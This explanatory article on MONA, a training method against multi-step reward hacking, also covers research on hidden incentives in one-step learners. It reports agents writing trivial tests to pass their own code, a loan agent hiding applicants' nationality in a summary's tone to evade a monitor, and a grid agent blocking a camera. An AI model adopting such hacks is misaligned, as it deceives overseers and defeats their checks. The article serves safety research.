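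The overseer gives the same scores in both cases. To prevent the hack under ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer would have to prefer thorough tests by more than 0.3, which is how much the trivial tests add to the later score. The overseer would therefore need to know the size of that gain. Under MONA, any preference for thorough tests is enough. But if the overseer rated both kinds equally, MONA would give the agent no reason to choose one over the other, and if the overseer preferred trivial tests, the agent would learn to write them.

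Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the agent might still set up a hack by accident or out of a tendency from earlier training. MONA also doesn't limit harm in the way that safety constraints on drug doses do, since it only stops training from rewarding one route to harm.

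### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks in which multi-step hacks were possible and easy to observe. The tasks can therefore show whether MONA prevents such hacks, but not how common they are elsewhere. In the main comparisons, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA received the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

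The first task resembles the example above. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Because Gemini was good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

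After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the agent's own tests but higher on separate tests that the agent never saw.

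The approval in this task did not reward coverage, so the MONA agent's more varied tests probably came from how the model already wrote tests. MONA did not make them worse, but a model that started out writing trivial tests might have continued to do so.

In the second task, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers made up the applicant data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

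The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the finances positively for a Welsh applicant, whom the invented data favoured, but presented the same figures as a cause for concern for an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4.

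The researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model to check whether this hack needed two steps. Early in training, the copy could exploit the hidden information roughly as well as the agent, so writing a slanted summary was enough. Later, the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to read signals from its first step when taking its second.

In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary agent still hid the information, perhaps because earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality. *Do models say what they learn?* similarly reports that a model with 7 billion parameters learned biased loan rules, such as approving all Canadian applicants, but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. So a developer can't rely on an agent's written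 explanation to reveal a hack, even when no monitor gives the agent a reason to hide it.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box enter the hole, and the designers want the agent to push in only one. The hack is to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole and then push in the blocking box too. If the intended solution takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25, the intended solution earns 0.90 points and the hack earns 1.75.

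Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimised, from one move to the full 50. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one move at a time solved the task as intended, while agents with long horizons learned the hack. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. With no approval, an agent with a very short horizon couldn't solve the task.

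In another version, blocking the camera required up to three boxes. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always hacked. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour, which shows that MONA can undo a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

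A further experiment was inconclusive because ordinary reinforcement learning produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their bids, but eventually returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

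### Where the approval comes from

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. An overseer with such a policy wouldn't need to train an agent, so MONA's usefulness depends on how well it works with less knowledgeable overseers.

Letting the overseer see outcomes can bring back hacking. The researchers tested this with loans by having a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and using the result as the approval. The agent learned to slant its summaries to influence the frozen copy. Optimising one step at a time didn't prevent this, because the approval now contained the later reward.

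Farquhar and colleagues expect approval to become less safe the more it depends on outcomes. The safest kind rewards an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. This rules out many good actions, so they generally favour asking the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, where people bet on the result. But traders who noticed a hidden signal in a loan summary might correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the hack without understanding it. In the version that depends most on outcomes, the overseer waits for the real outcome and uses it as the approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

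The theory behind MONA has the same weakness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the best achievable future reward, MONA finds an optimal policy, because its objective becomes Bellman's recursion. If approval equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. But both results measure success by the reward the designers wrote down. In Camera Dropbox, that reward is highest for blocking the camera, so approval that perfectly predicted it would favour the hack. Approval must instead reflect what the designers want.

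*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval learned from examples. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to the hack, and the reward was the difference between their predictions.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0% | 99.9% |
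| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they confirm its reported result without a new training run. Heath also reran a simpler version of the experiment. The last row comes from a single short run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the zero in that row is weak evidence of safety. Longer training might produce a capable and safe agent, or the hack might return. Heath tested only the grid game, not the results with language models.

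### What a one-step objective still allows

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. If the coding agent submitted its tests and program together, the choice in the first table would be a single decision between 1.5 and 1.6, and MONA would teach it to write trivial tests. The same applies to any language model that developers train by treating a whole answer as one action. Designers therefore need steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage.

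Even with separate steps, the coding agent could write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks like this are often easier to detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a programming benchmark in which agents can hard-code answers or edit the test files, offers some support. An AI judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, though this is weaker evidence that subtle hacks can be caught.

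A one-step objective can also prevent the agent from learning good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, looked like a mistake to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. Suppose an overseer gives a conventional move a 50% chance of winning and a strange one 30%, but the strange move's true chance is 80%. An ordinary agent can learn the strange move's value by winning with it, whereas a MONA agent learns to keep playing the conventional move unless the overseer changes the estimate.

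In Go, this loss brings no safety benefit, because the reward for winning exactly matches what the designers want. The trade-off is better when the reward is unreliable and a bad plan could do serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. But they warned against using a monitor's findings as a training signal in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better.

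### When a one-step learner changes its own users

MONA assumes that a one-step objective makes training ignore later effects. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this assumption can fail. They consider a news recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by making better predictions, or by changing its audience so that clicks become easier to predict, for example by driving away readers with varied tastes. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data.

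A learner with a one-step objective normally doesn't pursue this second route, because its training doesn't connect today's recommendation with tomorrow's audience. The incentive exists but is hidden from the learner, and an outer training loop that compares learners over time can reveal it.

The main outer loop in their experiments was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still optimises one step, but the outer loop keeps the learners that score best, regardless of how they achieve their scores.

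In the first of two small tests by Krueger and colleagues, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. If both normally have a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 from it in the next round. A learner with a one-step objective should ignore the later benefit.

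The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous action, which it can't see. The table shows the learner's reward in the current round.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. A one-step learner should therefore defect every time, averaging −0.5 per round, whereas constant cooperation would average 0. Cooperation is harmless here, but it shows that the learner is giving up current reward to improve its future situation.

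The standard learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests when there was no outer loop, but they often did not under population-based training with large populations. More frequent replacements also made failure more likely.

Failures occurred even when the outer loop scored learners on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it starts from a better position. Steady cooperators score 0 and steady defectors score −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperators.

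A similar correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with a discount factor of zero and actions chosen at random 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating in 80% to 90% of rounds. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly recorded cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection, which made the two actions look about equally good. If the learner could see its previous action, it would find that defecting earned more whichever action came before. Designers who want a one-step learner to stay short-sighted therefore have to check what information is missing from its context.

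The proposed remedy, context swapping, is to run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy after every round. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to favour the cooperator. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent replacement, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

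Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. They compared recommenders with and without population-based training over 20 trials. Population-based training improved prediction accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and shifted the mix of readers faster. Among recommenders with equal accuracy, those with population-based training caused more change only when accuracy exceeded 60%.

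Readers in the simulation were certain to change somewhat, so the result concerns how much change the outer loop added. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation, so recommenders need another remedy. In real services, readers also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender, which makes the recommender's influence harder to identify. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model both sources of change together and study when repeated retraining can keep up with them.

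People can also form an outer loop. A company may test several one-step recommenders for a month and keep the one with the most clicks, which favours any recommender that has made its readers more predictable or more compulsive. Developers could undermine MONA in the same way. If they train 20 coding agents with MONA and keep the one whose programs pass the most tests that it wrote itself, they will tend to select the agent that happens to write the easiest tests. Judging the agents on tests that none of them wrote would remove that advantage.
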